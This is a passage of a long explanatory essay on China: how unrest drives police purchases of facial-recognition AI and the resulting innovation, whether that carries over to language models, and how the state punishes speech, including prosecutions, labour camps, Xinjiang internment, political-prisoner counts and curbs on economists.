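AI_(i,t+1) = β·Unrest_(i,t) + α_t + γ_i + δ_t·X_i + ε_(i,t)

The variable AI is the number of facial-recognition contracts that local public security agencies sign in the next quarter. α_t controls for anything that affects the whole country in a given quarter, and γ_i controls for anything permanent about a prefecture, such as a large police force. X_i covers local conditions such as income and population. The coefficient β shows whether police buy more than usual after more unrest than usual. It is about 0.20, so a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest goes with a rise in purchases of a fifth of a standard deviation. In raw numbers, about 18 extra events in a quarter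 go with less than one extra contract.

Something else, such as a local economic boom, might cause both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists also estimated the effect using only the unrest that weather predicts. When protests break out somewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether one also breaks out in a given prefecture, but the storm alone gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. This method produced a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38, but that figure depends partly on how the computer randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 divisions was 0.24. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, and agencies that bought AI later hired fewer officers and gave more of their new recruits desk jobs.

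#### Does the technology reduce unrest?

Police buy more AI where unrest is common, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. The economists therefore tested whether weather that usually leads to unrest has less effect in places that already have a lot of police AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a rise of one standard deviation in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. One standard deviation more police AI cut this effect by a quarter, to about 0.69. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from police use of AI and not just from having a modern local government.

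#### Contracts and new software

The last link matters most for China's place in AI. The economists couldn't observe the motive for a contract, so they counted it as politically motivated if a public security agency signed it just after a quarter of above-median unrest. To estimate the effect of these contracts, they used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing the growth in a firm's software after its first such contract with growth at firms that had no contract.

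Two years after winning a police contract, firms had produced about 10.7 more products than they otherwise would have, a rise of almost 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were commercial. Firms that later won contracts had not been growing faster beforehand, so the police don't seem to have simply picked firms that were already doing well.

Any government contract might help a firm by bringing it money or useful connections. The economists therefore also compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in the same areas of unrest.

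| Extra software products after two years | All | Government | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| First police contract after unrest | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Same, with unrest predicted from weather | 9.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Police contract compared with other public contracts | 9.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Same comparison, adjusted for firm size and contract value | 4.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 |

None of the figures in the last row differs reliably from zero. Beraja and colleagues argue that this adjustment removes too much, because a large contract is one way police spending helps a firm. When they made the same adjustment using unrest predicted from weather, the overall effect was again about 4 products and did differ reliably from zero. The extra benefit of working for the police is therefore probably real, but it may be less than half as large as in the main comparison.

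Police contracts signed after unrest also led to at least as much commercial software as those signed in quiet periods, so the political motive didn't push firms away from ordinary customers. Firms with politically motivated contracts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, when only about 1 per cent of such firms exported at all. The economists treat exports as a sign that a firm has reached the technological frontier, but they took many of the export deals from a bibliography about governments that buy AI surveillance, so the exports partly reflect other states' demand for the same tools.

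#### Data as well as money

Police contracts may help AI firms so much because they give them access to data. One contract in Heilongjiang province, signed in August 2018, required a facial-recognition system that would cover at least 30 million people. No private customer could offer as many faces, and a firm can use what it learns from the project in software for shops or banks.

Three of the four economists tested this explanation in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). They compared firms that won contracts from police agencies able to record a lot of surveillance video with firms whose agencies could record little. The firms with access to more data went on to develop more commercial software. *AI-tocracy* adds that firms wrote more software for storing and managing data after winning a police contract, as one would expect if the contract gave them large amounts of data.

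### What the contracts don't show

A count of products gives a minor application for shops the same weight as a major advance. Beraja and colleagues call what they measure "frontier innovation" for short, but acknowledge that the new products are mostly what Joel Mokyr calls micro-inventions, meaning improvements to an existing technology. Their results are therefore compatible with the argument that China can catch up but can't lead. Police contracts could help researchers turn known ideas into more products even if fear makes them avoid strange new ones.

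The economists also found no sign that contracted firms harmed rivals by taking their staff or customers. But they looked only at facial recognition, and they say they can't tell whether its growth took people and money from other kinds of AI.

The study shows that some firms did better with police contracts than without them. It doesn't compare China with a freer version of itself, or show that these gains exceed what China loses through censorship, emigration or the fear that the state will seize a successful company. The economists say that such costs could outweigh the benefits of the cycle, and they don't claim that Chinese AI rests mainly on repression.

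State purchases can help technology in democracies too. Beraja and colleagues mention France's nuclear programme, Israel's high-tech sector and DARPA, the American military research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. An authoritarian state has the narrower advantage of being able to collect and share personal data on a scale that courts or voters elsewhere might stop. If democratic governments bought more AI, they could get much of the same benefit without the repression.

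### Do the findings carry over to language models?

In the working-paper version of their study, Beraja and colleagues name two conditions under which autocracy and innovation strengthen each other. The technology must help the ruler stay in power, and the ruler's demand for it must lead to innovation in other uses. Facial recognition meets both conditions, while language models meet them only in part.

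Language models can help the party censor posts, but a chatbot can also undermine the party line in private, as Berg argued. A face-recognition camera in a public square doesn't pose that risk to the government.

The state has less useful data to offer developers of language models than developers of facial recognition. Police hold more labelled pictures of faces than any company could collect, but these are of little use for language models, and firms can gather most of the text they need themselves. Government records such as court judgments and medical files could help with specialised products in law and medicine, but they are unlikely to determine who builds the best general model.

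Police data does not appear to have given Chinese companies a decisive advantage in developing language models. Megvii and Yitu grew large on facial recognition, but neither became a leading developer of language models. The best-known Chinese models came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which started in surveillance.

The state can also help with money and direction, but it came to general AI late. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a sceptic and a believer debate whether China is racing to build AGI. The sceptic points out that Beijing used to favour surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation, and that its much-publicised AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. The believer replies that in spring 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo (the party's top decision-making group) explicitly called for the development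 of general AI. Both can be right, since the leadership may have changed its mind. But the contracts Beraja and colleagues studied ended in 2019, so their results can't show whether the new policy has worked.

The findings could become more relevant if the next advances come from systems that learn about the physical world from video. Chinese cities record an enormous amount of video, and a firm that trained robots or vehicles on it would gain from the state much as the facial-recognition firms did.

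The gains from police contracts don't extend to independent safety work. A firm that sells to the police has good reason to make its system accurate and hard to fool, which is a kind of safety, but much less reason to let its researchers publish the system's faults. The police supply the firm's data and would dislike the findings.

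## Are people prosecuted or sent to labour camps for what they say?

Chinese courts do send people to prison for peaceful speech, mostly about politics, religion or ethnic minorities. A researcher who publishes the faults of a police system may therefore risk prosecution as well as an employer's anger. In 2013 China abolished the old labour camps to which police could send people. But convicts still have to work in ordinary prisons, and from about 2017 the authorities interned a very large number of people in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live.

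### The charges

Prosecutors can choose among several articles of the Criminal Law when they want to punish speech.

| Charge | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble (Article 293) | 5 years, or 10 for people who repeatedly organise others to do it |
| Inciting subversion of state power (Article 105) | 5 years, or 15 for ringleaders and serious cases |
| Inciting separatism (Article 103) | 5 years, or 15 for ringleaders and serious cases |
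| Subversion of state power (Article 105) | Life |
| Separatism (Article 103) | Life, or death if the harm is especially grave |
| Espionage (Article 110) | Life, or death if the harm is especially grave |
| Passing state secrets abroad (Article 111) | Life, or death if the harm is especially grave |
| Leaking state secrets inside China (Article 398) | 7 years |

"Picking quarrels" began as a charge for street fights and bullying. In 2013 China's highest court and prosecution office extended it to people who spread false information online and cause serious disorder. On 13 February 2026 a court in Hangzhou used the charge against the activist Zou Wei and the writer Zan Aizong, who had joined a seaside ceremony for Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel peace laureate who died in custody in 2017. Zou was sentenced to three and a half years in prison and Zan to at least three, according to *Chinese court imprisons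 two defenders for commemorating Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo* (2026), an alert from the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD).

Liu himself had been serving 11 years on a charge of inciting subversion, for essays and a petition that called for democracy. Huang Xueqin, a journalist and women's rights advocate, got five years on the same charge. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin 184* (2024) reports that the court rejected her appeal in secret without notifying her lawyers. The charge can also cover what people do abroad. Cheng Fangwei, a student at the University of Sydney, joined pro-democracy protests there and returned to China at the end of 2024. A court secretly sentenced him to six years, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026), a newsletter from an organisation that Chinese exiles and scholars founded in 1989.

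Of these charges, those involving state secrets could most easily be used against a technical researcher, because the secrecy law lists science and technology among the subjects that can be secret. Officials can also decide during an investigation whether a document was secret.

In 2021 China made it a crime to insult the country's "heroes and martyrs", punishable by up to three years in prison. That year a court sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months after he questioned the official number of Chinese soldiers killed in a border clash with India.

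The charge doesn't always reveal the motive. Some legal observers think the authorities sometimes choose a non-political charge to make a case less sensitive, according to *Elder Li Yingqiang Charged With Inciting Subversion After Church Crackdown* by Dui Hua, an American foundation that tracks Chinese prisoners. Cao Yongliang, a villager in Shanxi province, spent years petitioning for compensation after officials damaged his house while blowing up an illegal coal mine. In 2021 the local government paid him 50,000 yuan to stay away from Beijing during the party's centenary. He went back to petition after the celebrations, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison for extortion.

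China's government says it has no political prisoners, only people who broke the law. Article 35 of the constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but Article 51 says citizens may not use their rights to harm the interests of the state. When reporters asked about an American scientist in Chinese custody, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said judicial authorities follow the law and China has no "so-called" wrongful detention, according to Newsbeast's *Αμερικανός σεισμολόγος κρατείται σχεδόν δύο χρόνια με κατηγορία κατασκοπείας στην Κίνα*.

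This reply would be more convincing if the courts were independent of the party. Human Rights in China reports that in November 2026 Xi told the courts to uphold party leadership and also to exercise judicial power independently. Chinese courts acquit fewer than one defendant in a thousand.

### Detention outside the ordinary criminal process

Most people who get into trouble for a remark never go before a judge. Police can decide on their own to detain someone for up to 15 days for a minor public order offence. The detention leaves no criminal conviction, but a university can still use it as grounds for dismissal.

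Residential surveillance at a designated location is far more serious. Police hold a suspect for up to six months in a place of their choosing outside the regular detention system, often with no contact with family or a lawyer. The law allows it in national security and terrorism cases and for suspects with no fixed home in the area, which lets police use it more widely. A draft amendment of November 2026 would limit it to national security and terrorism cases, according to Human Rights in China. The change would protect petitioners who are far from home, but police could still hold people they suspect of inciting subversion this way.

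The party's anti-corruption investigators can detain people outside the criminal courts and without access to a lawyer, under a system called *liuzhi* ("retention in custody"). It covers party members and public officials, including managers at public universities and research institutes. *China Monitor #3* (2026), a bulletin from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), reports that investigators held 38,000 people this way in 2024. Most of these cases concern alleged corruption, not speech, but the party often treats disloyalty as part of the offence.

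Some people end up in psychiatric hospitals. The activist Yin Xu'an disappeared in August 2025 on his way to a Beijing hospital for treatment of severe high blood pressure, and his lawyer found him in a psychiatric hospital in Hubei province 15 months later. A 14-year-old boy asked during a livestream in July 2025 whether Xi was a "dictator". According to his own account, summarised in Dui Hua's *Early Release of Erza Jin*, he then spent several months in a psychiatric hospital before the authorities moved him to a correctional school.

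People may also remain confined after they finish their prison terms. The land-rights activist Chen Jianfang completed a sentence of four and a half years for inciting subversion, which ended in October 2023. Human Rights in China reports that she was still under house arrest three years later.

Conditions in custody add to the fear. CHRD's *Swept Under the Rug* (2026) examined more than 200 cases of torture in detention between 2016 and 2025. In 35 per cent of the cases, prisoners of conscience reported inadequate medical care, and 16 people died in detention, apparently as a result. One in five said they had been beaten, and 15 per cent said interrogators had tortured them to force a confession. CHRD selected these cases because they involved torture, so the percentages don't show how common torture is among all prisoners.

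### Re-education through labour and prison labour

Under re-education through labour, police could send people to labour camps without trial. The system began in 1957 and allowed terms of up to three years, which could be extended by a fourth. According to official figures from 2008, 350 camps held about 160,000 people. Most were there for petty crime, drugs or prostitution, but police also used the system against petitioners, religious believers and critics. In 2011, for example, police in Chongqing sent Ren Jianyu, a young village official, to a camp for two years for reposting criticism of the government online.

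The national legislature's standing committee abolished the labour camp system on 28 December 2013, and many of the camps became drug rehabilitation centres. Criminal courts now imprison critics and believers instead, sometimes for longer. Li Maiying, a retired employee of an education bureau in Shandong province, practises Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the party banned in 1999. Police sent her to a labour camp for a year in 2004 and for 18 months in 2011. In 2022 a court sentenced her to four years in prison for putting up stickers praising the movement.

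The Prison Law of 1994 still requires every convict who is fit for work to do it, whatever their crime. Radio Free Asia's *报告揭中国监狱黑幕 酷刑强迫劳动成常态* (2026) covers an investigation by the campaign group Safeguard Defenders, based on the experience of 59 former prisoners from 16 provinces and municipalities. They described forced labour, violence, political education and long periods of solitary confinement. The group didn't choose the 59 at random, but their accounts came from across the country.

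Many countries make convicts work, and a 1930 convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO) permits this after a court conviction if the prison stays in charge of the work. But a 1957 ILO convention forbids forced labour as a punishment for expressing political views. China ratified both in 2022. If a court jails someone for a political essay and the prison makes them sew clothes, China is breaking the 1957 convention, even though the labour camps have gone.

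### Internment and forced labour in Xinjiang

The claim that China still has labour camps usually refers to Xinjiang. From about 2017 the authorities detained Uyghurs, Kazakhs and members of other mostly Muslim groups without trial in a network of guarded camps. Researchers commonly estimate from leaked documents, satellite images and interviews that the camps held around a million people at their height. China has never published a number. The United Nations human rights office concluded in August 2022, partly from 40 interviews, that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

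Speech was only one of many reasons for internment. A leaked spreadsheet from Karakax county lists people whom officials detained for wearing a veil, applying for a passport or having relatives abroad. They were looking for anyone who might turn against the state, and treated religious practice and foreign contacts as warning signs.

China's government calls the camps vocational training centres that taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people at risk of extremism. In December 2019 the head of Xinjiang's government announced that all trainees had "graduated". Journalists who visited later found some of the sites closed. But the authorities turned others into ordinary detention centres, and many people from the camps later received formal prison sentences. According to official statistics, prosecutors in Xinjiang charged more than half a million people, for crimes of every kind, in the five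 years from 2017.

Forced labour in the region goes beyond the camps. *State-Imposed Forced Labour and Crimes Against Humanity in the Uyghur Region*, a report that Human Rights in China summarised in November 2026, describes three separate systems of forced labour. In one of them, officials transfer rural people into factory jobs. One contributor finds that many of these transfers, like work in the camps, amount to enslavement. The government says the transfers are voluntary and reduce poverty. Some workers probably want the wages, but people can't refuse freely if they know that refusing could look like extremism.

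### What happened to individual scholars

The longest sentences have gone to Uyghur scholars. Ilham Tohti taught economics at Minzu University in Beijing and ran a website meant to improve understanding between Uyghurs and Han Chinese, the country's majority. He wrote about unemployment among Uyghurs and argued that the state should respect rights they already had under Chinese law. Police detained him in January 2014, and in September a court in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, sentenced him to life in prison for separatism. According to CECC, his family has not been able to visit him since 2017, and a prison guard got seven years for telling other prisoners about Tohti's poor health.

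Rahile Dawut, an anthropologist at Xinjiang University, studied Uyghur shrines and folklore, partly with government grants. She disappeared in December 2017, and a court tried her a year later for endangering state security. Her life sentence became public only in September 2023. Her case shows that even a subject the state has funded can become dangerous to study when policy changes.

Tashpolat Teyip, the former president of Xinjiang University, was a geographer who used satellite images to study dry lands. The authorities detained him in 2017, and a court later gave him a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which courts usually reduce to life in prison. Chinese officials have called it a corruption case. His scientific work didn't protect him, though it doesn't seem to have caused his arrest.

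Arslan Abdulla, a former dean of humanities at the same university, got 18 years. Dui Hua's *Student Sentenced to Six Years After Returning to China* reports that Aihemaiti Tuerxun, a scholar of minority languages and literature, is imprisoned in Urumqi until about 2035 on an undisclosed charge.

Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised the leadership much more directly. In 2018 he published an essay opposing the removal of presidential term limits, and Tsinghua suspended him the next year. In February 2020 he blamed Xi's style of rule for the early handling of Covid-19. Police took him from his home on 6 July 2020 and accused him of using prostitutes, which his friends said was invented. They released him after six days. Tsinghua dismissed him, but no court convicted him.

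Xu Zhangrun lost his career for attacking Xi Jinping by name, while Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur, was sentenced to life in prison for much milder writing. Ethnicity explains part of this difference, but whether someone organises others also matters. Xu Zhiyong, a Han legal scholar who once taught at a Beijing telecommunications university, helped to found a citizens' movement and joined a private meeting of activists in 2019. In 2023 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for subversion.

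### Counts of political prisoners

The Chinese rights group Weiquanwang compiles the most widely used count, a monthly list of names titled *中国大陆在押政治犯、良心犯月度报告* (2026). It had 1,719 people at the end of 2025 and 1,608 on 30 September 2026. A similar database, CHRD's *Prisoners of Conscience Data, Mainland China* (2026), had 1,359 people serving sentences and 172 awaiting trial on 19 September. CHRD defines prisoners of conscience as people who lost their liberty "for peacefully exercising or defending human rights". The two totals are close partly because the database takes in every case on Weiquanwang's list.

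Both are counts of known cases, so the real number is higher. Weiquanwang calls its list the tip of an iceberg. The group needs reliable information about each person it lists, which is hardest to get in Xinjiang and Tibet. It also removes anyone on bail, under surveillance at home or with a suspended sentence, so the fall of 111 in nine months is poor evidence that China has become more tolerant. In September 2026 the group learned of 56 releases, two deaths in custody and 28 new cases.

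The list also covers more than people jailed for political opinions. It includes petitioners and Hong Kong activists such as Joshua Wong and Chow Hang-tung. Falun Gong members make up a large share. They are 14 of the first 16 people in the September list of releases. One of them, Liu Bobin, had been a senior engineer at a state toolmaker in Harbin. A court sentenced her to six years for her faith rather than her work.

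### Has anyone been punished for a technical finding?

There is no widely known case of a Chinese court jailing an AI researcher for a technical result, and none of the people above went to prison for one. A case could have gone unreported, since Chinese courts publish few political judgments and hold many security trials in secret. But rights groups follow scholars closely, and the arrest of a well-known AI researcher over a published paper would be hard to hide.

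The closest recent case from the sciences is Youlin Chen's. Chen is a Chinese-born American seismologist who uses seismic data to detect nuclear tests. Police arrested him at Beijing airport on 5 November 2024, after he travelled to China to see relatives and lecture at two universities. The authorities charged him with espionage in May 2025. ABC News' *Family says US seismologist has been detained in China* (2026) reported in July that he had still not been tried.

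Chen's wife told Reuters that officials had questioned him more than 100 times about his research on North Korean nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests*. An adviser to the family believes China wants his expertise to hide its own tests better. His supporters say he used public data and never had access to classified information. Antena 3's *Un seismolog american e arestat în China de doi ani*, citing the BBC, says it is unclear whether his work touched on China's nuclear programme. If his family is right, published research was enough to get him charged with spying, but the evidence is secret and the subject is far more sensitive than most work on AI.

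Programmers have gone to prison for code that defeats censorship. A developer known as haruue contributed to Hysteria, an open-source tool for getting around China's internet controls. According to the project, state security officers in Jiangxi province arrested him in December 2025, and a court sentenced him in October 2026 to three and a half years in prison for damaging computer systems. His case differs from a prosecution for reporting facts the state dislikes, because he had helped build a tool it forbids.

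The closest parallel to a researcher who finds a fault in an AI model is in computer security. In 2016 police arrested Yuan Wei, who had found a weakness in a Chinese dating website and reported it through WooYun, a platform for such reports. The company had thanked him but later complained to the police that he had taken user data. American prosecutors have brought similar cases, so his arrest is weak evidence about party rule. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because its engineers had reported a severe software flaw to the American foundation responsible for the software without promptly telling the ministry. Nobody went to prison. The ministry objected to the order in which the company had informed people and did not dispute the finding.

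### Why a few cases can deter many people

A list of 1,608 names in a country of 1.4 billion is about one person in 900,000. People sometimes conclude that the risk is too small to affect how anyone behaves, but this confuses the number of prisoners with the risk to a person who speaks. The number of cases is

N = n × s × p

where n is the number of people with something forbidden to say, s is the share who say it, and p is the chance of prison for those who do. Suppose 10,000 scholars have a criticism to publish and the state jails one in every 100 who publish. If nobody is afraid, 100 scholars go to prison. If fear silences 99 per cent of them, only 100 publish and one goes to prison. The risk to each critic is the same, but the second country looks a hundred times more tolerant.

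Prison is only the worst of many penalties, and some of the others don't require a conviction. Police reprimanded doctors who warned colleagues about Covid-19, the economist Zhu Hengpeng reportedly disappeared after remarks in a private chat, and some AI staff can't leave the country. Contacts abroad can be dangerous too. Human Rights in China reports that in November 2025 a court upheld a seven-year espionage sentence for Dong Yuyu, a columnist at a state newspaper. His son says Chinese citizens could now come under scrutiny just for keeping up ties abroad. Most successful AI researchers have such ties.

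Chinese journalists can be silenced without being imprisoned. In 2024 a reporter at Beijing News revealed that tanker trucks were carrying cooking oil after hauling fuel, without being properly washed in between. Another reporter there later said that the story had made the higher-ups "really unhappy", and that the paper no longer writes about such complaints even when it has evidence.

The absence of jailed AI researchers is therefore a stronger sign of tolerance on subjects they publish about often. It probably does show tolerance for technical work on the safety of language models, since Chinese papers on that subject appear every month. But few researchers may have risked writing about harm done by the police's own AI systems, which could be why none have been jailed for it.

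## What may be taught and said about the economy

Economists use much of the same mathematics and statistics as AI researchers, but their results often show how well or badly the party is running the country, so their experience helps show where tolerance for technical work ends. Chinese students learn the same standard economic models as students elsewhere, alongside Marxist ones, so sceptics of China's AI prospects who say its universities can't teach economics properly are mostly wrong. Economists face much tighter limits when they speak in public than in the classroom.

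### What students must learn

All Chinese undergraduates, including future AI engineers, must take politics courses, which make up roughly a tenth of a typical degree. One covers the basic principles of Marxism, including the theory of surplus value, which holds that profit comes from work that employers don't pay for. Since 2023, another has covered Xi Jinping's political thought.

Economics students also take political economy, which in China means Marxist economics. The education ministry's 2018 standard for economics degrees lists it as a basic subject, along with microeconomics, macroeconomics and econometrics (the use of statistics to test economic claims).

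Some universities have added courses on Xi's economic thought. Justin Yifu Lin, a Peking University professor and former chief economist of the World Bank, summarised these ideas for the party's main newspaper in *Xi Jinping Thought on Economy* (2025). He credits Xi with extending Marxism to explain technology and productivity, and argues that Western theories can't guide China's development because they come from mature capitalist economies. But he says Chinese economists needn't reject the "rational elements" of Western economics.

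### The push for Marxist economics

In January 2015 the education minister, Yuan Guiren, said universities must keep textbooks that promote "Western values" out of their classrooms. He then announced an investigation into the use of foreign textbooks, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. A strict ban would have removed many standard economics textbooks, but Chinese students still use translations of American ones.

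Later that year Xi called for a new theory based on China's own experience. Academics now call this party-approved Marxist economics "socialist political economy with Chinese characteristics", and universities promote it alongside mainstream economics. The Taipei Times reported in 2022 that the government had set up seven research centres for it at top universities, where researchers draft textbooks and write policy advice. The state's yearly list of social science projects eligible for funding contained only a handful on political economy before 2016, but 18 by 2019.

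In a 2016 petition to the education ministry, some Marxist professors asked for at least half of the economics curriculum to be Marxist. They warned that graduates would otherwise become "grave diggers of the socialist economic system". NDTV, citing a co-author of the petition, reported that dozens of scholars supported it. The ministry never adopted the quota, and three of the four subjects named above from its 2018 standard are mainstream.

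The money has drawn economists towards the party's vocabulary, but scholars who work on the new theory disagree about private business. One undergraduate textbook uses Marx's idea of exploitation to argue that state ownership makes China's system superior. Jiang Yu, a researcher at a government think tank, wants to keep profit-seeking investors out of medical services. But Liu Yuanchun, who lectured the party's top leaders in 2022, stresses Marx's view that capitalism created enormous wealth, and sees European welfare states as a model.

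In May 2026 Xi was still calling on scholars to speed up work on a Chinese system of knowledge in philosophy and the social sciences, as Brasil 247's *Xi defende avanço do sistema intelectual chinês em filosofia e ciências sociais* reported.

### How mainstream economics took over

The petitioners were reacting to the long decline of Marxist economics. *Competing Economic Paradigms in China*, a history of the years 1976 to 2016, describes how neoclassical economics replaced Marxism as the dominant approach. Neoclassical economics, the standard approach in most countries, starts from the choices that people and firms make in markets. Chinese economists rebuilt their profession on the American model, partly with foreign help. From 1985, for example, the Ford Foundation paid for visiting professors to teach Western economics at Renmin University in Beijing.

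Qiu Haiping, a specialist on Marx at Renmin, complained about the same change in March 2015. In the 1980s, he wrote, every economics degree included Marxist political economy. From the 1990s universities added courses in microeconomics, macroeconomics and econometrics, and more and more of them dropped political economy. Some journals stopped publishing Marxist papers, and universities competed to hire people with foreign doctorates. Qiu wanted the government to step in, which gave him a reason to exaggerate, but the history supports his main point.

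Peking University's National School of Development, which Lin helped found, offers students from other departments a second degree in economics. Its core courses are principles of economics, intermediate microeconomics, intermediate macroeconomics and econometrics, much like those at an American university. Lin has a doctorate from the University of Chicago. Chinese economists depend heavily on foreign research, and their output suffered when Google left China in 2010.

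### What lecturers avoid

The party discourages some conclusions without banning the theories behind them. Document No. 9, an internal directive from 2013, told officials to resist neoliberal ideas such as full privatisation. A lecturer can still explain why private firms are often more efficient, but has good reason not to conclude that the state should sell its oil companies and banks.

No published rule forbids a particular economic model, but economists take a risk when they apply economics to the party itself. In 2018 Guizhou University dismissed the economist Yang Shaozheng after he estimated how much party staff cost taxpayers, and a court later convicted him of inciting subversion and sent him to prison. Peking University dismissed another economist, Xia Yeliang, in 2013. He had called for democracy, but the university said he was a poor teacher.

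### Economists punished for public comment

Zhu Hengpeng's case shows that even private remarks can be dangerous for the speaker. He was deputy director of the economics institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a think tank that answers to the State Council. In 2024 he reportedly criticised the state of the economy, and perhaps Xi, in a private group on WeChat, China's main messaging service. The Taipei Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the authorities detained him that April. He lost his post, and CASS reassigned the institute's director and party secretary. Nobody outside knows exactly what he wrote, but one account mentions a reference to Xi's mortality, which could have mattered more than anything he said about the economy.

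Gao Shanwen and Fu Peng, chief economists at two brokerages, got into trouble because their speeches spread widely. Fu told a closed event in Shanghai in November 2024 that the middle class was shrinking and that official consumer prices were a poor guide to demand. Gao said in Shenzhen on 3 December that China had probably overstated its growth by 10 percentage points over three years. China Digital Times, an American site that archives censored material, reported that censors deleted recordings of both speeches and that WeChat blocked both men's accounts. Fu denied a rumour that regulators had summoned him.

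Official growth for 2021 to 2023 adds up to about 17 per cent. If Gao was right, the true figure was about 7 per cent, or a little over 2 per cent a year. He gave a similar estimate at an event in Washington, and the authorities reportedly opened an investigation within weeks. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Economist Silenced by Authorities* reported that he missed a planned talk at Nankai University in January 2025 for what the organisers called personal reasons. He died of cancer in July 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who was Gao Shanwen?*.

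The punishments have continued. In April 2025 CASS closed the public policy centre that Zhu had run. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News linked the closure to He Bin, a scholar there who had written that China was wrong to match American tariffs. Zhu's disgrace is another possible reason. On 28 June 2026 Zheng Yuhuang, a former associate professor at Tsinghua University, told an audience in Beijing that he was pessimistic about the economy and expected the trouble to last 20 to 30 years. A listener reported him, and two police officers called him out of the room to question him. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reported that platforms wiped his accounts and thousands of videos on 2 July.

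Not every blocked account is political censorship. In October 2026 WeChat restricted the account of Ren Zeping, a well-known economist who sells investment courses. New rules on marketing financial products had just come into force (UA.News, *China restricts economist Ren Zeping's WeChat account*), and in July an investor had complained of losing more than 10 million yuan after following Ren's views. Censors look for pessimism, but Ren had recently written that the stock market was recovering.

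### Rules for people who comment on the economy

The president of CASS, Gao Xiang, issued ten prohibitions, which United Daily News described in September 2024, citing The Economist. The first bars staff from publishing or using material that violates party discipline, and another bars them from giving interviews to foreign reporters without permission. Party inspectors visited the academy's economics institute in 2024 and told staff to report on their colleagues and look out for "two-faced people", the party's term for members who only pretend to be loyal.

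Financial firms also control what their economists say. Bloomberg's *China Investment Bank Bans Bearish Research, Displays of Wealth* (2023) reported that an internal memo at China International Capital Corporation barred analysts from making negative comments about the economy or markets, even in private. After Gao's and Fu's speeches, the securities industry's association told firms to review their chief economists' remarks in advance. Fu Fangjian, a finance professor at Singapore Management University, partly defended the tighter rules, saying that some analysts publish false claims on behalf of interest groups, but he warned against creating a climate of fear.

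Ordinary internet users get similar warnings. In December 2023 Weibo, a social media platform, told some users to avoid pessimism about the economy, and the Ministry of State Security described negative comments as a threat to national security. According to China Digital Times, around the same time censors deleted an interview that had been online since 2012, in which the economist Wu Jinglian called for more market reform.

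Foreigners have also lost access. Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, attended 25 China Development Forums in a row. The organisers barred him from speaking in public sessions in 2024 and didn't invite him in 2026. He concludes in *The sad demise of China's economic debate* (2026) that China's culture of open argument about economic policy has disappeared.

Some prominent economists still speak frankly, so Roach goes too far. Yao Yang, a former head of the National School of Development, told the newsletter Sinification in October 2026 that Beijing had "turned the screws too tightly" on local government debt, and that he was less sure than before that China would avoid stagnation like Japan's (Mardell, *An Interview with Yao Yang*). In a speech, Li Daokui of Tsinghua put real unemployment at 10.2 per cent, twice the official rate. *China's Crisis Deepens* (2026), published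 by China Worker, a socialist campaign site hostile to the party, reports the speech and mentions no penalty.

Li and Gao both contradicted official figures. Rank may explain part of the difference, because Li has long advised the leadership. Reach probably matters too, since Gao's speech went viral in Chinese, while Yao gave his interview to a foreign newsletter. Neither explanation is certain, and that uncertainty encourages self-censorship.

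### Missing statistics

The government can also avoid unwelcome research by withholding data. In mid-2023 the unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3 per cent, and the statistics bureau stopped publishing it. The bureau resumed several months later with a new measure that excluded students. There is a reasonable case for excluding them, but the new rate can't be compared directly with the old one. When the new rate reached 18.9 per cent in August 2025, as Stephen G. noted in *China on AI Job Loss*, the lower figure did not show whether young people were better off than in 2023.

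This gap makes it harder to study AI's effect on jobs. The break came soon after ChatGPT's release, when researchers needed consistent figures on young workers, who may be among the first to lose jobs to language models.

### Chinese research on AI and jobs

Chinese economists study whether AI destroys jobs, and many think it does. Researchers at Peking University analysed more than a million online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They found that recruitment fell more in jobs more exposed to language models, such as accounting, editing, sales and programming, according to The Straits Times' *Xi's AI ambitions collide with China's fragile employment market*.

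Other estimates vary widely. The Insider's *В Китае с 2021 года число вакансий в профессиях, уязвимых для ИИ* cites two Chinese studies that Bloomberg collected. One found that AI had reduced hiring by 5.2 per cent between 2023 and early 2026, and the other that AI had cut vacancies by 21 per cent and average pay by 4 per cent. Bloomberg's own analysis covered about 10 million advertisements from July 2021 to June 2025, during which the total number halved. Advertisements for the most exposed occupations fell by about 10 percentage points more than the rest.

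AI may not have caused the whole difference. The property market collapsed in the same years, and from late 2020 the party imposed heavy fines and new rules on internet companies, which employ many programmers. To separate AI's effect from these other causes, an economist has to estimate how many jobs the party's fines and rules eliminated, which is a more politically sensitive question than how many jobs AI replaced.

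Companies make the effect harder to measure. Workers told Reuters that Chinese firms were cutting jobs in small, quiet rounds to avoid government scrutiny, according to Khaleej Times' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026). Cuts of more than 10 per cent of a workforce need official approval. Journalists can't easily report on the cuts either. A financial reporter in Beijing said his publication had listed layoffs and unemployment as topics that require "caution", according to Lingua Sinica's *The Economic Downturn and China's Silent Press*.

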